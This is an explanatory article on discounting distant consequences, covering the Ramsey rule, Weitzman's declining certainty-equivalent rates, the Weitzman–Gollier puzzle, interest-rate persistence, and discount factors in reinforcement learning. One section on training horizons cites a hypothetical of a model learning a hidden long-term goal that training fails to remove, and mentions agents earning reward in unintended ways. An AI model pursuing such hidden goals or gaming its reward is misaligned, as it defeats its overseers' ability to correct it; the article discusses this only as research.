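# Declining discount rates under uncertainty and what they mean for AI agents with long horizons

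## What discounting does to distant consequences

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments do it when they compare the price of a flood barrier or a cut in carbon emissions with benefits that arrive over decades or centuries. Computer scientists do it when they train a program to collect reward over many steps. Both use mostly the same mathematics, and in both a modest change to a single number can determine whether the distant future counts for a lot or almost nothing.

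### Factors and rates

The *discount factor* for a date is the weight given today to one unit of value that arrives on that date. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the economic and philosophical literature, defines the discount factor D(t) as the largest amount of consumption that society should be willing to give up now to get one unit back after t years. If D(50) = 0.2, society should be willing to give up at most 0.2 units today to get one unit in fifty years.

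The *discount rate* r is the proportional rate per year at which the discount factor D(t) falls. A constant rate gives *exponential discounting*, D(t) = e^(−rt), in which the discount factor shrinks by the same proportion every year. The table shows what one future unit is worth today at three constant rates.

| One unit arriving in | 1% a year | 4% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
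| 100 years | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| 400 years | 0.018 | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 1.4 trillion |

The highest and lowest of these rates give present values that differ by less than a factor of two over ten years, by a factor of 400 over a century, and by a factor of about 26 billion over four centuries. At 7%, a benefit of a trillion dollars in 400 years would justify spending roughly seventy cents now.

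The discount rate may also vary from year to year. The *average rate* to a given date is the constant rate that would give consequences at that date the same weight. The *forward rate* is the rate that applies between that date and the next. Suppose the rate is 4% for fifty years and 2% from then on. At year 100 the forward rate is 2% but the average rate is 3%, so the discount factor is e^(−3), or 0.05. Using the forward rate instead would give 0.14, nearly three times the correct value. By year 400 the average rate has fallen to 2.25%, still above the forward rate.

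### Reasons to discount

People who agree on a discount rate may have different reasons for it, and the reasons do not all apply to the same things. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, made the most important distinction, between discounting money and discounting enjoyment. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5% should value £100 now and £105 in a year equally, because they can exchange either sum for the other. It does not follow that an hour of enjoyment loses 5% of its value by coming a year later. Economists call discounting welfare only because it comes later *pure time preference*, and write its rate as δ.

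A second reason is that people in the future may be richer, so that an extra unit of consumption does them less good. The simple Ramsey rule combines this with pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (the elasticity of marginal utility) measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, an extra unit does half as much good if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. People t years from now consume e^(gt) times as much as people today, so an extra unit does them e^(−ηgt) times as much good. Multiplying by e^(−δt) for pure time preference gives e^(−(δ+ηg)t), which is exponential discounting at the rate δ + ηg.

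Because η is partly a moral judgement, *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) tests intuitions about it by asking how much of a dollar someone would accept losing in order to transfer it to a person who consumes half as much as the giver. Accepting a loss of at most 25% implies an η of about 0.4, while accepting up to 75% implies an η of 2. The growth term can also be negative. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, an η of 2 with no pure time preference would give a discount rate of −2%, and a unit of consumption would be worth more later than now.

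The best-known disagreement over these inputs concerns climate change. According to Greaves, the Stern Review, a British report of 2007, used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which gives 5%. A loss a century away therefore counts about 37 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's, and that difference accounts for almost all of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions. Although the debate tends to focus on δ, three quarters of the gap between the two rates comes from the growth term, ηg.

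Third, there is the return on capital. If investments yield 4% a year, 0.018 units set aside today will grow to one unit in a century, and a project that uses more than that to achieve the same result wastes resources. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-run rate at 4.5%, and describes the return on capital and δ + ηg as two competing readings of the social discount rate, which is the rate a government or planner uses to compare costs and benefits at different dates. The two would be equal in an economy that saved exactly the right amount. Real economies do not, and Greaves argues that δ + ηg then tests whether a project is better than consuming the resources now, while the return on capital tests whether it is better than the next investment available.

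The last reason is that the beneficiaries, or the benefit, may not survive to that date. With a constant *hazard rate* h, meaning the chance per year of ceasing to exist, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−ht). This has the same form as an exponential discount factor, so analysts can add h to the discount rate. Stern's δ of 0.1% includes no pure time preference, only an assumed yearly risk of human extinction. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 67% chance of lasting four. Millner and Heal call both the figure and the assumption that it stays constant somewhat arbitrary.

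### Whether delay alone should count

Only one of these reasons, pure time preference, makes lateness matter in itself. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against it more fully in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981). He accepted that distant effects are often less certain and that the people who feel them will often be richer. But these facts correlate only roughly with time, so an analyst who discounts for time instead of for the facts themselves will go wrong whenever the correlation fails. For instance, if building an airport destroys a stretch of countryside, no one could have reinvested the enjoyment that next year's walkers lose, so the return on capital gives no reason to count the losses of later walkers for less. Parfit concluded that a difference in timing is "in itself morally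 neutral".

The usual reply is that a δ of zero would require people to save too much. Under Ramsey's undiscounted rule, a family with £500 a year would save about £300, which he conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Greaves reports a later calculation by Kenneth Arrow in which, on plausible assumptions, the present generation would have to save over two thirds of its income for people who will be richer anyway. Parfit answered that a limit on how much one generation must sacrifice is a separate moral principle and should be stated as such. If we could use the same resources to prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, the limit would have no bearing on the choice, yet a discount rate may still favour preventing the minor one. This seems a good reason not to use a discount rate in place of the limit, though it leaves open how large the limit is.

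A different defence rests on special ties. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and this defence extends that to nearer generations because they are closer kin. Parfit objected that such a preference should level off (the fifth generation has no more claim on us than the sixth) and that it cannot excuse inflicting grave harm. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, finds neither objection convincing. Ramsey may not have held a single view on discounting. He had discounted the distant future in an earlier private talk at Cambridge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the explanation that he used his personal rate in the talk and the public rate in print.

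Many economists prefer to derive the discount rate from behaviour rather than moral argument. Nordhaus held that the discount rate on goods is in principle observable in markets. On this view, interest rates reflect what people demand in return for waiting, and a democratic government that substitutes a philosopher's rate is being paternalistic. But Greaves notes that impatience about one's own later years is poor evidence about how to treat other people's lives. And the people most affected by consequences a century away do not trade today. Millner and Heal show that this matters even when every parent cares about their children's welfare, and so indirectly about all later generations. A planner who also gives each later generation some direct weight is more patient than the parents, and hence more patient than the market. Government bonds also typically run for no more than thirty years,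 so there is hardly a riskless rate to observe for longer periods.

For public decisions with effects beyond the lifetimes of people alive today, the case against pure time preference looks stronger, and market returns still measure the opportunity cost of the money. But competent people still disagree about δ, η and future growth, and the arguments so far don't determine a single discount rate.

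### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, or *agent*, by reward: the agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts so as to score more. Its designers must decide how much later rewards count. They do so with a discount factor per step, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, and the agent learns to maximise

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. This is exponential discounting with steps in place of years, and γ = 0.99 amounts to a rate of about 1% per step. An agent with γ near zero is short-sighted, while one with γ near one gives distant rewards almost full weight.

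The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which practitioners call the *effective horizon*. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling an experimental engine, gives the usual rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account. This is not a sharp cutoff, since rewards beyond the hundredth step still carry 37% of the total weight. The horizon's length in time depends on how often the agent acts. A controller that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of ten seconds. The engine study therefore adjusts γ to the control interval so that the horizon always covers the same physical time.

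As γ rises, the best policy can change and then change back. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch of a fork yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a total discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². The best policy takes this branch only at middling values of γ. When γ is very low, the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily to matter, and when γ is very high, the later loss almost cancels the gain.

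Designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to how much the future matters. If rewards are bounded and γ is below one, the discounted sum of rewards stays finite over an infinite horizon, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that standard methods then have strong convergence guarantees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that larger discount factors helped with planning far ahead but made learning less stable. Some economists have defended a positive δ on the similar ground that undiscounted sums over an infinite future may not converge. Greaves cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that a tiny positive rate, such as 10^(−100) per cent a year, would solve that problem.

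Language models are usually trained without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly set γ to 1, because a response always ends, and that in many set-ups the only reward comes at the end. A lower γ would penalise length by shrinking that final reward for longer answers. At γ = 0.999 per token (a word or piece of a word), the reward for a correct answer would fall to 0.37 of its full value after a thousand tokens and 0.007 after five thousand. *GEM* (2025) observed the effect with discounting over whole turns of interaction. When a small language model was trained to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, lower values of γ pushed it towards binary search, the strategy that needs the fewest guesses.

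### Training horizons and trained systems

The γ used in training is a property of the training procedure, and the trained system's choices can show different time preferences. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a model that earns reward for gold coins collected within ten minutes might learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time. A model with this goal could also do well in the ten-minute window, so training would not necessarily remove that goal.

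In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) set the discount factor γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward counted, and had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered the agent's immediate reward but raised its reward one round later, so a short-sighted agent should always defect. Simple learning algorithms did defect. But when an outer loop periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best, agents often came to cooperate with their future selves. The outer loop compared results over many rounds, so it favored agents that gave up immediate reward for later reward, even though γ = 0 made each learner ignore later reward.

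Foresight can also enter through the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers recommender systems that choose each item separately, by its predicted effect on some long-term measure of engagement. Under mild assumptions, repeated deployment and retraining lead such a system to the same policy as full long-horizon reinforcement learning. *MONA* (2025) deliberately puts foresight into the reward. Its agents optimise only the reward for the next action, but that reward reflects an overseer's judgement of where the action will lead. This is meant to produce far-sighted behaviour without giving the agent a reason to build long chains of actions that earn reward in unintended ways. The value of γ is therefore weak evidence of how patient a trained system will be, and its patience has to be judged from its choices.

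The arithmetic above assumes a known discount rate, but nobody knows the right rate for a century ahead, so an agent, whether a government or a machine, needs a way to weigh distant consequences when several rates are credible. Averaging the candidate discount factors produces an effective rate that declines with the horizon. Ramsey noticed a difficulty with declining rates in 1928. If every generation applies a higher rate to its own first fifty years, people today and people fifty years from now will disagree about how to weigh the same two dates. A schedule that restarts from the present at every moment can likewise lead a single agent to reverse its earlier plans, while a schedule with fixed dates does not. For AI agents with long horizons, this raises the question of whether a declining rate makes them safer, because they give less weight to what comes later, or easier to exploit, because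 they may reverse their plans.

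## Why averaging over uncertain rates gives a declining rate

Suppose a government must decide today whether to pay for something that will yield one unit of benefit in a century, and its advisers think the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal odds. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that discounting at the average rate of 4% undervalues the benefit, and that the single rate that values it correctly falls as the benefit moves further into the future. He credited the economist Christian Gollier, who had reached similar conclusions from a different starting point, with making the idea clear to him.

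### The derivation

Number the possible futures, or scenarios, j = 1, 2, …, n. Scenario j has probability p_j and discount rate r_j. Weitzman lets each rate vary over time, but the argument is easier to follow with constant rates. In scenario j, one unit arriving after t years is worth e^(−r_j t) today. Since nobody knows which scenario holds, the unit's expected value today is the probability-weighted average of these discount factors:

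A(t) = Σ p_j e^(−r_j t)

In the example, A(100) = ½ × 0.368 + ½ × 0.0009 = 0.184. The *certainty-equivalent rate* is the one rate that gives the same discount factor as this average. It is an average rate:

R(t) = −ln A(t) / t

At 100 years this comes to 1.69%. Differentiating A(t) and dividing by −A(t) gives the forward rate:

F(t) = Σ w_j(t) r_j, where w_j(t) = p_j e^(−r_j t) / A(t)

The forward rate is therefore a weighted average of the candidate rates. Each rate's weight is the share that its scenario contributes to today's value of a unit at year t. At t = 0 the weights equal the probabilities, but as t grows, a scenario with a high rate contributes less and less. In the example, the weight on 7% relative to the weight on 1% halves about every twelve years.

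| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Averaged factor | Weight on the 1% scenario | Average rate | Forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 51.5% | 3.96% | 3.91% |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 85.8% | 2.80% | 1.85% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 99.8% | 1.69% | 1.01% |
| 400 | 0.018 | under 10^(−12) | 0.009 | almost 100% | 1.17% | 1.00% |

By year 100 the forward rate has almost reached 1%. The average rate falls more slowly because it includes the early decades, when the 7% scenario still mattered. At long horizons that scenario adds almost nothing to the present value, so the unit is worth about half of what it would be if the rate were known to be 1%, and the average rate exceeds 1% by about ln 2 / t.

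Weitzman also derives how fast the forward rate falls:

dF/dt = −Σ w_j(t) (r_j − F(t))²

The sum on the right is the variance of the candidate rates under the current weights. It is positive as long as at least two different rates are possible, so the forward rate falls at every date. In the example, the forward rate falls by 0.09 percentage points a year at first and by less than 0.001 points a year after a century. The decline is slower when the candidate rates are closer together. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) compares the 1% and 7% pair with rates of 3% and 5%, which have the same mean. The average rate for the narrower pair is still 3.6% at 100 years and 3.2% at 400.

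As the horizon grows, the weight on the lowest candidate rate approaches 100%, however improbable that rate is. If the 1% rate had a 1% chance of being right, it would still carry more than half the weight after about 77 years, and the forward rate at year 100 would be 2.2%. The average rate over those 100 years would be higher, at 5.4%, because the low-rate scenario's discount factor is multiplied by its small probability. An unlikely low rate can therefore determine how the far future is discounted relative to slightly nearer years, while both still have little weight today.

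Weitzman was mainly interested in comparing distant dates. At a known rate of 4%, a catastrophe 400 years away counts only 1.8% as much as the same catastrophe 300 years away, and he thought that almost nobody feels this way. When we average over the 1% and 7% scenarios, it counts 37% as much. Uncertainty about later rates does not undo discounting over the near term. If the rate were known to be 4% for the next fifty years and uncertain only afterwards, discounting over those fifty years would still reduce the value of everything beyond year 50 by 86%.

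### Why the average is over factors

A discount factor is the present value of one unit received in the future. If two discount rates are equally likely, the expected present value is the average of their discount factors. Averaging the rates first gives a lower value because the discount factor depends exponentially on the rate. At 4%, a unit received in a century is worth about 0.018 today, so a three-point rise in the rate can lower its value by only 0.017, while a three-point fall raises it by 0.35. This follows from *Jensen's inequality*. When a curve bends upwards, as e^(−rt) does when plotted against r, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average r.

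Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, apply this to $1,000 arriving in 200 years. At the average rate of 4%, it is worth 34 cents today. Averaging the discount factors for 1% and 7% instead gives $68, 200 times as much. The argument depends on averaging present values. Averaging future values gives the opposite result, an objection economists call the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

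### A continuous range of rates

People who are unsure of a rate rarely have just two candidates in mind. The *gamma distribution*, a common family of distributions over positive numbers, turns a continuous range of rates into a simple formula. It gives rate r a probability density proportional to r^(α−1) e^(−βr), where α and β are positive numbers, and its mean is α/β. Discounting over t years multiplies this density by e^(−rt). The result is proportional to r^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)r), which is another gamma distribution with β + t in place of β. The averaged discount factor and the forward rate follow directly:

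A(t) = (β/(β+t))^α and F(t) = α/(β+t)

The forward rate starts at the mean, α/β, and falls towards zero. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) points out that zero is the lower bound of the gamma distribution, so the forward rate again converges to the lowest possible rate. Weitzman fitted a gamma distribution to economists' survey answers in 2001 and called the method gamma discounting.

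When α = 1, the discount factor becomes 1/(1 + t/β), which is the simple hyperbola 1/(1+kt) with k equal to the mean rate. With a mean of 4%, β is 25 and the factor is 1/(1+0.04t). The average rate is 1.6% at 100 years and 0.7% at 400, lower than in the two-rate example because rates below 1% are now possible. Setting α = 1 also makes rates near zero more likely than any others, which is a strong assumption about very long horizons.

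So an agent that discounts exponentially in every scenario, but does not know its own rate, gives delayed rewards the weights of *hyperbolic discounting*. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, notes that biologists and psychologists have justified hyperbolic discounting by averaging over uncertain hazards in the same way. In *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, Farmer and Geanakoplos start from experiments in which people and animals appear to discount this way, and argue that it can be rational for agents unsure of their future discount rates. The averaging alone does not fully support their title, because the formula gives weights only for dates as seen from today. After s years, an agent that kept to those weights would be using β + s in place of β. An agent that went back to β would have a sliding schedule and could reverse its earlier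 plans.

The convergence to the lowest rate also depends on exponential discounting within each scenario. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, consider someone who discounts hyperbolically but does not know the right k. They find that the effective k for the far future approaches the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the possible values, which is 1.75% if 1% and 7% are equally likely. The discount factor with k = 7% never falls below a seventh of the one with k = 1%, so the less patient scenario always keeps some influence on the average.

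### What the result requires

Weitzman sets out conditions under which A(t) is the right weight. The government must decide now, before anyone learns which scenario holds. Newell and Pizer note that if it could postpone the project, it would also have to count the value of waiting to see whether rates rise or fall. The project must also be small compared with the world economy, and its payoff must not depend on which scenario holds. Suppose the benefit in a century averages one unit but is two units in the 7% scenario and zero in the 1% scenario. It is then worth 0.0009 units today instead of 0.184. If the two units came in the 1% scenario instead, it would be worth 0.368.

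The decline also requires uncertainty about the rate to persist. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, in *Declining Discount Rates*, point out that independent yearly shocks to the rate produce no decline. If a fresh coin toss each year set the rate at 1% or 7%, the average discount factor would shrink by the same proportion every year, and the average rate would stay at 3.96%. Over a century, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the factor at year 100 would be 0.019, about a tenth of its value when a single toss sets the rate permanently.

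Real interest rates lie between these extremes. Suppose the rate switches at random between 1% and 7%. If it stays at each level for ten years on average, the forward rate falls only from 4% to about 3.6%. With average stays of fifty years, the forward rate settles at 2.4%, and with stays of two hundred years, at 1.5%. Reversion to a mean stops the decline before it reaches the lowest rate, and the faster the reversion, the sooner the decline stops. Weitzman accepted this, but said his result would hold approximately over centuries if reversion were slow enough, even if it failed over millennia.

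*Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (2013) gives a formula for the long-run forward rate in a standard model where random shocks push the rate away from its mean m and it drifts back. If σ is the long-run standard deviation of the rate and T is the typical time a deviation lasts, the forward rate settles at m − σ²T. With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2%, deviations lasting ten years give a long-run rate of 3.6%, and deviations lasting fifty years give 2%. The long-run rate can even be negative, because the model allows negative interest rates, which also compound. *Discounting the distant future* (2023) concludes that the mean and spread of past rates are compatible with any long-run rate below the mean, depending on how long deviations last.

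Weitzman had two reasons to expect lasting uncertainty. First, the return on capital a century from now depends on technology, population, the environment and politics, which are hard to predict that far ahead. People in 1900 could not have foreseen computers. Second, even if interest rates revert to a mean, nobody knows exactly what that mean is. An error about the mean persists, so it has the same effect as a permanent difference between scenarios.

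### How persistent interest rates have been

Newell and Pizer estimated persistence from yields on long-term US government bonds between 1798 and 1999. In the simplest version of their model, each year's deviation from the mean rate is a fraction ρ of the previous year's deviation plus a new shock. If ρ is 0, a shock affects only that year's rate, and if ρ is 1, the rate follows a *random walk*, in which shocks never fade. They estimated ρ at 0.976, with a standard error of 0.011, which means a deviation takes nearly thirty years to halve. Such estimates tend to be too low when the true value is close to 1, and tests that allow for this could not rule out a random walk.

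With the other parameters held at typical estimates, their formula gives a forward rate of 3.6% after a century if ρ is 0.96 and about 1% if ρ is 1. Because the result is so sensitive to ρ, they simulated 100,000 future paths for each of two models, both starting at 4% in 2000. In the random walk model, the forward rate fell to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. In the mean-reverting model, it stayed above 3% for 200 years and reached 1% only after 400. Compared with a constant 4% rate, a benefit 400 years away was worth about 43,000 times as much in the random walk model and 131 times as much in the mean-reverting model.

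For carbon emissions the difference was much smaller, because much of the discounted damage comes in the earlier decades. Avoiding a ton of carbon was worth $5.74 at a constant 4% rate, $6.52 with mean reversion (14% more) and $10.44 with a random walk (82% more).

Newell and Pizer preferred the random walk, although the standard tests were inconclusive. They thought that after thirty or forty years of unusually low rates, it is more natural to expect low rates to continue than to return to the old average. The mean-reverting model had also forecast badly. Fitted only to data up to 1899, it gave a 95% range that lay entirely above actual rates from the late 1930s on. But there is no need to choose one model. If each has a 50% chance of being right, a benefit in 400 years is worth about 21,000 times as much as at a constant 4%. If the random walk has only a 25% chance, the benefit is still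 worth 11,000 times as much. As in the 1% and 7% example, the model that gives lower rates dominates at long horizons.

In *Discounting the distant future*, a 2004 working paper published in a journal in 2007, Groom, Koundouri and colleagues fitted five models to the same data. Besides the original two, they tried one with changing volatility, one in which the economy switches between low-rate and high-rate regimes, and a "state-space" model in which the strength of mean reversion drifts over time.

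| Model | Forward rate at 20 years | At 100 years | At 400 years | Value of avoided carbon, compared with constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting | 3.91% | 3.51% | 1.41% | +12% |
| Random walk | 3.85% | 2.17% | 0.34% | +80% |
| Changing volatility | 3.96% | 3.42% | 0.04% | +11% |
| Regime-switching | 4.22% | 4.09% | 0.70% | −9% |
| State-space | 2.79% | 2.10% | 1.61% | +152% |

The state-space model has the highest forward rate at 400 years and yet gives carbon the highest value, because its rate drops early, when most of the damage that matters occurs. Groom and colleagues preferred it because it came closest to the forward rates implied by inflation-indexed bonds, but that test covers only thirty years of a 400-year forecast. Uncertainty seems to explain little of the early drop. With the parameters they report, a starting rate of 4% moves quickly towards about 2.6%, so the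 model mostly predicts that rates will fall. A predicted fall is a good reason to use a lower rate later, but Weitzman's argument relies on uncertainty about the rate.

The data had a more basic problem. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2015), in *Declining discount rates and the 'Fisher Effect'*, pointed out that the series used nominal interest rates up to 1950 and real (inflation-adjusted) rates afterwards. Most of the persistence came from the nominal part, and smoothing the data over three years had added more. If real rates had always reverted quickly to their mean, the schedule might have been almost flat. They therefore modelled nominal rates and inflation separately, derived the real rate from the two, and still found a decline. Starting from 4%, forward rates fell below 3% after 25 years, below 2% after 170 and below 1% after 400. The value of avoiding a ton of carbon rose to $14.20,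 36% more than under Newell and Pizer's random walk. This supports the direction of the effect, but the speed of the decline still varies considerably between methods.

Governments have used such estimates directly. According to Cropper and colleagues, Britain's 2003 schedule starts at 3.5% and steps down in a pattern taken from Newell and Pizer's random walk model. In the United States, *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) follows the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 method, which starts at a near-term rate of 2% and matches the later decline to newer estimates of interest-rate uncertainty by Michael Bauer and Glenn Rudebusch. A low starting rate leaves less room for a decline. In Newell and Pizer's model, uncertainty multiplies the value of a benefit 400 years away by 530 million when the initial rate is 7%, but by just over 100 when it is 2%.

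## The opposite result from future values and its resolution

The discount rate falls with the time horizon when present values are averaged across scenarios, but rises when future values are averaged. *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy* (Gollier 2003) starts from the fact that money spent on a project could have earned a return elsewhere. A safe project returning 1% a year turns one dollar into about $7 after 200 years. If capital markets are equally likely to return 0% or 5% a year, a dollar invested there becomes either $1 or about $17,000, for an average of more than $8,600. An investor who cares only about the average should therefore turn the project down, even though it beats the market if the market returns 0%.

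On this view, a project that pays one unit after t years should cost no more than x, where x is the sum that would grow to one unit on average if invested in the market. So x Σ p_j e^(r_j t) = 1, and the corresponding average rate is

G(t) = ln(Σ p_j e^(r_j t)) / t

This rate starts at the mean of the candidate rates and rises towards the highest, because the scenario with the highest rate compounds fastest and eventually makes up most of the average. The table shows both rules applied to equally likely rates of 1% and 7%.

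| Years ahead | Average rate, present values | Average rate, future values | Value of one unit, present values | Value of one unit, future values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96% | 4.04% | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| 30 | 2.80% | 5.20% | 0.432 | 0.210 |
| 100 | 1.69% | 6.31% | 0.184 | 0.0018 |
| 400 | 1.17% | 6.83% | 0.009 | about 1 in 720 billion |

A dollar arriving in a century is worth about 18 cents today under the *expected net present value* rule and 0.2 cents under the *expected net future value* rule.

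### Why the date of averaging matters

In one example, a project costs 5 cents today and pays a guaranteed dollar in 100 years. The government must decide now whether to fund it. Immediately afterwards, it learns whether the discount rate will be 1% or 7% from then on.

Suppose the government borrows against the future dollar as soon as it learns the rate. It can raise 37 cents at 1% but only 0.09 cents at 7%. After paying 5 cents for the project, it is 32 cents ahead or 5 cents behind, an average gain of 13 cents. Now suppose it borrows the 5 cents instead and repays the loan out of the dollar in year 100. By then the debt has grown to 14 cents at 1% or $54.83 at 7%. The government ends up 86 cents ahead or $53.83 behind, an average loss of about $26, so the project now fails.

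Yet within each scenario the two plans are equivalent. At 1%, a gain of 32 cents today grows to 86 cents in a century, and at 7%, a loss of just under 5 cents grows to $53.83. People alive today bear the risk under the first plan, and people in year 100 bear it under the second. Averaging the outcomes in year 100 treats a dollar then as equally valuable in both scenarios, although a sum invested today has grown 1,100-fold in one and less than threefold in the other. Averaging the outcomes today assumes only that a dollar today is equally valuable in both scenarios.

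Converting to any other date would give yet another rate. If the government converted both the cost and the benefit to year 50 before averaging, the rate in this example would be exactly 4%. Gollier first concluded that he and Weitzman were both wrong, because neither rule relied on anyone's preferences.

### An agent that adjusts its consumption

*How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman 2009; journal version 2010) added the missing preferences. In its model, a single agent representing society owns a stock of capital. Each year the agent consumes some of the capital, and the rest grows at rate r_j in scenario j. The agent first decides whether to take on a small, safe project, then learns which scenario holds and chooses the consumption path that maximizes its welfare.

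Let M_j(0) be the welfare that one more unit of consumption today would add in scenario j, and M_j(t) the welfare that one more unit in year t would add, after any pure time preference. By consuming one unit less today, the agent can consume e^(r_j t) units more in year t. If this swap raised welfare, the agent would make it, and if it lowered welfare, the agent would do the reverse. On the best path neither helps, so

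M_j(0) = e^(r_j t) M_j(t)

This is the *first-order condition*, and it holds in every scenario. A project that costs x today and pays one unit in year t raises expected welfare if

Σ p_j M_j(t) ≥ x Σ p_j M_j(0)

The first-order condition allows two substitutions. Replacing M_j(t) with e^(−r_j t) M_j(0) and dividing by the sum on the right gives

x ≤ Σ q_j e^(−r_j t), where q_j = p_j M_j(0) / Σ p_i M_i(0)

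This is Weitzman's average of discount factors with adjusted probabilities. Replacing M_j(0) with e^(r_j t) M_j(t) gives

x Σ s_j(t) e^(r_j t) ≤ 1, where s_j(t) = p_j M_j(t) / Σ p_i M_i(t)

This is Gollier's average of future values with a different adjustment. Both sets of weights add up to one, as probabilities do, but the weights are larger for scenarios where an extra unit is worth more. Both formulas are rearrangements of the same inequality, so they set the same limit on x and give the same discount rate.

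That rate falls from Σ q_j r_j towards the lowest candidate rate as the horizon lengthens. The weights q_j do not depend on t, so the earlier averaging proof applies with q_j in place of p_j. In the future-value formula, the weights s_j(t) change with t. They shift away from the high-rate scenarios as the horizon lengthens, because an extra unit in year t is worth less and less there. This shift more than offsets the faster compounding in those scenarios.

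### When Weitzman's formula is exact

Suppose the welfare from consuming C is ln C, which corresponds to η = 1 in the Ramsey rule. One more unit then adds 1/C, and the first-order condition makes consumption grow at the rate r_j − δ, so that C_j(t) = C_j(0) e^((r_j − δ)t). The present value of all this consumption, discounted at r_j, must equal the initial capital K. In each year's term, the growth factor e^(r_j t) cancels the discount factor e^(−r_j t), which leaves C_j(0) Σ e^(−δt) = K. Hence

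C_j(0) = K(1 − e^(−δ))

The rate r_j drops out because, with logarithmic utility, two effects cancel exactly. A higher return makes people richer, which encourages them to consume more today, but it also rewards saving, which encourages them to consume less. An extra unit today is therefore worth the same in every scenario, so q_j = p_j and Weitzman's original formula is correct.

The corrected future-value rule agrees with the present-value rule. With rates of 1% and 7%, the 1% scenario gets 99.75% of the weight for year 100. One dollar invested today then has a weighted future value of $5.42 instead of $550, and dividing one by 5.42 gives the same present value of 18 cents.

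For other values of η, Weitzman's formula is only approximate. *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* (Gollier, 2009) shows that when η is above 1, people consume less today if returns turn out to be low. An extra unit of consumption today is then worth more in the low-return scenario, so that scenario gets more weight than its probability, and the formula gives too high a rate. When η is below 1, the formula gives too low a rate.

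The companion paper *Expected net present value, expected net future value, and the Ramsey rule* (Gollier, 2009) works through a case with δ = 2%, η = 2 and equally likely returns of 2% and 8%. The agent consumes 2% of its wealth in the first year if returns are low and 5% if they are high. An extra unit is therefore worth 6.25 times as much in the low-return scenario, which gets 86% of the weight. The discount rate starts at about 2.8% and falls to 2.1% at 100 years, compared with 5% and 2.7% under Weitzman's formula.

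Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, applies the same correction to a continuous range of returns, with no pure time preference and η above 1. Initial consumption is then proportional to the return r, so an extra unit of consumption has a value proportional to r^(−η). Multiplying a gamma distribution by this term replaces α with α − η, and if α exceeds η, the forward rate becomes (α − η)/(β + t). If returns have a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3%, α is 4, and an η of 3 cuts the forward rate to a quarter of its uncorrected value at every date. A higher η lowers the discount rate here but raises it in the simple Ramsey rule for a growing economy, because the simple rule takes growth as given and derives the rate, whereas Weitzman takes the return as given and lets growth adjust.

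### Freeman's and Traeger's explanations

In *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Freeman (2009) thought that a solution should not need risk aversion, because the planner in the original puzzle was indifferent to risk. In his model, people receive an income that they must consume at once. They already know their consumption today, and they receive news about how much they will have later. If they learn that they will be much richer, they want to borrow, so the interest rate has to be high for lending and borrowing to balance. High rates thus coincide with a rich future, in which an extra unit of consumption does little good.

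Consumption today is the same in every scenario, so q_j = p_j and Weitzman's formula is exact for any η. Freeman concludes that only the present-value rule is right, because a planner using the future-value rule would reject some projects that raise welfare. In the 1% and 7% example, the planner would wrongly reject every project that costs between 0.2 and 18 cents for each dollar it pays a century from now.

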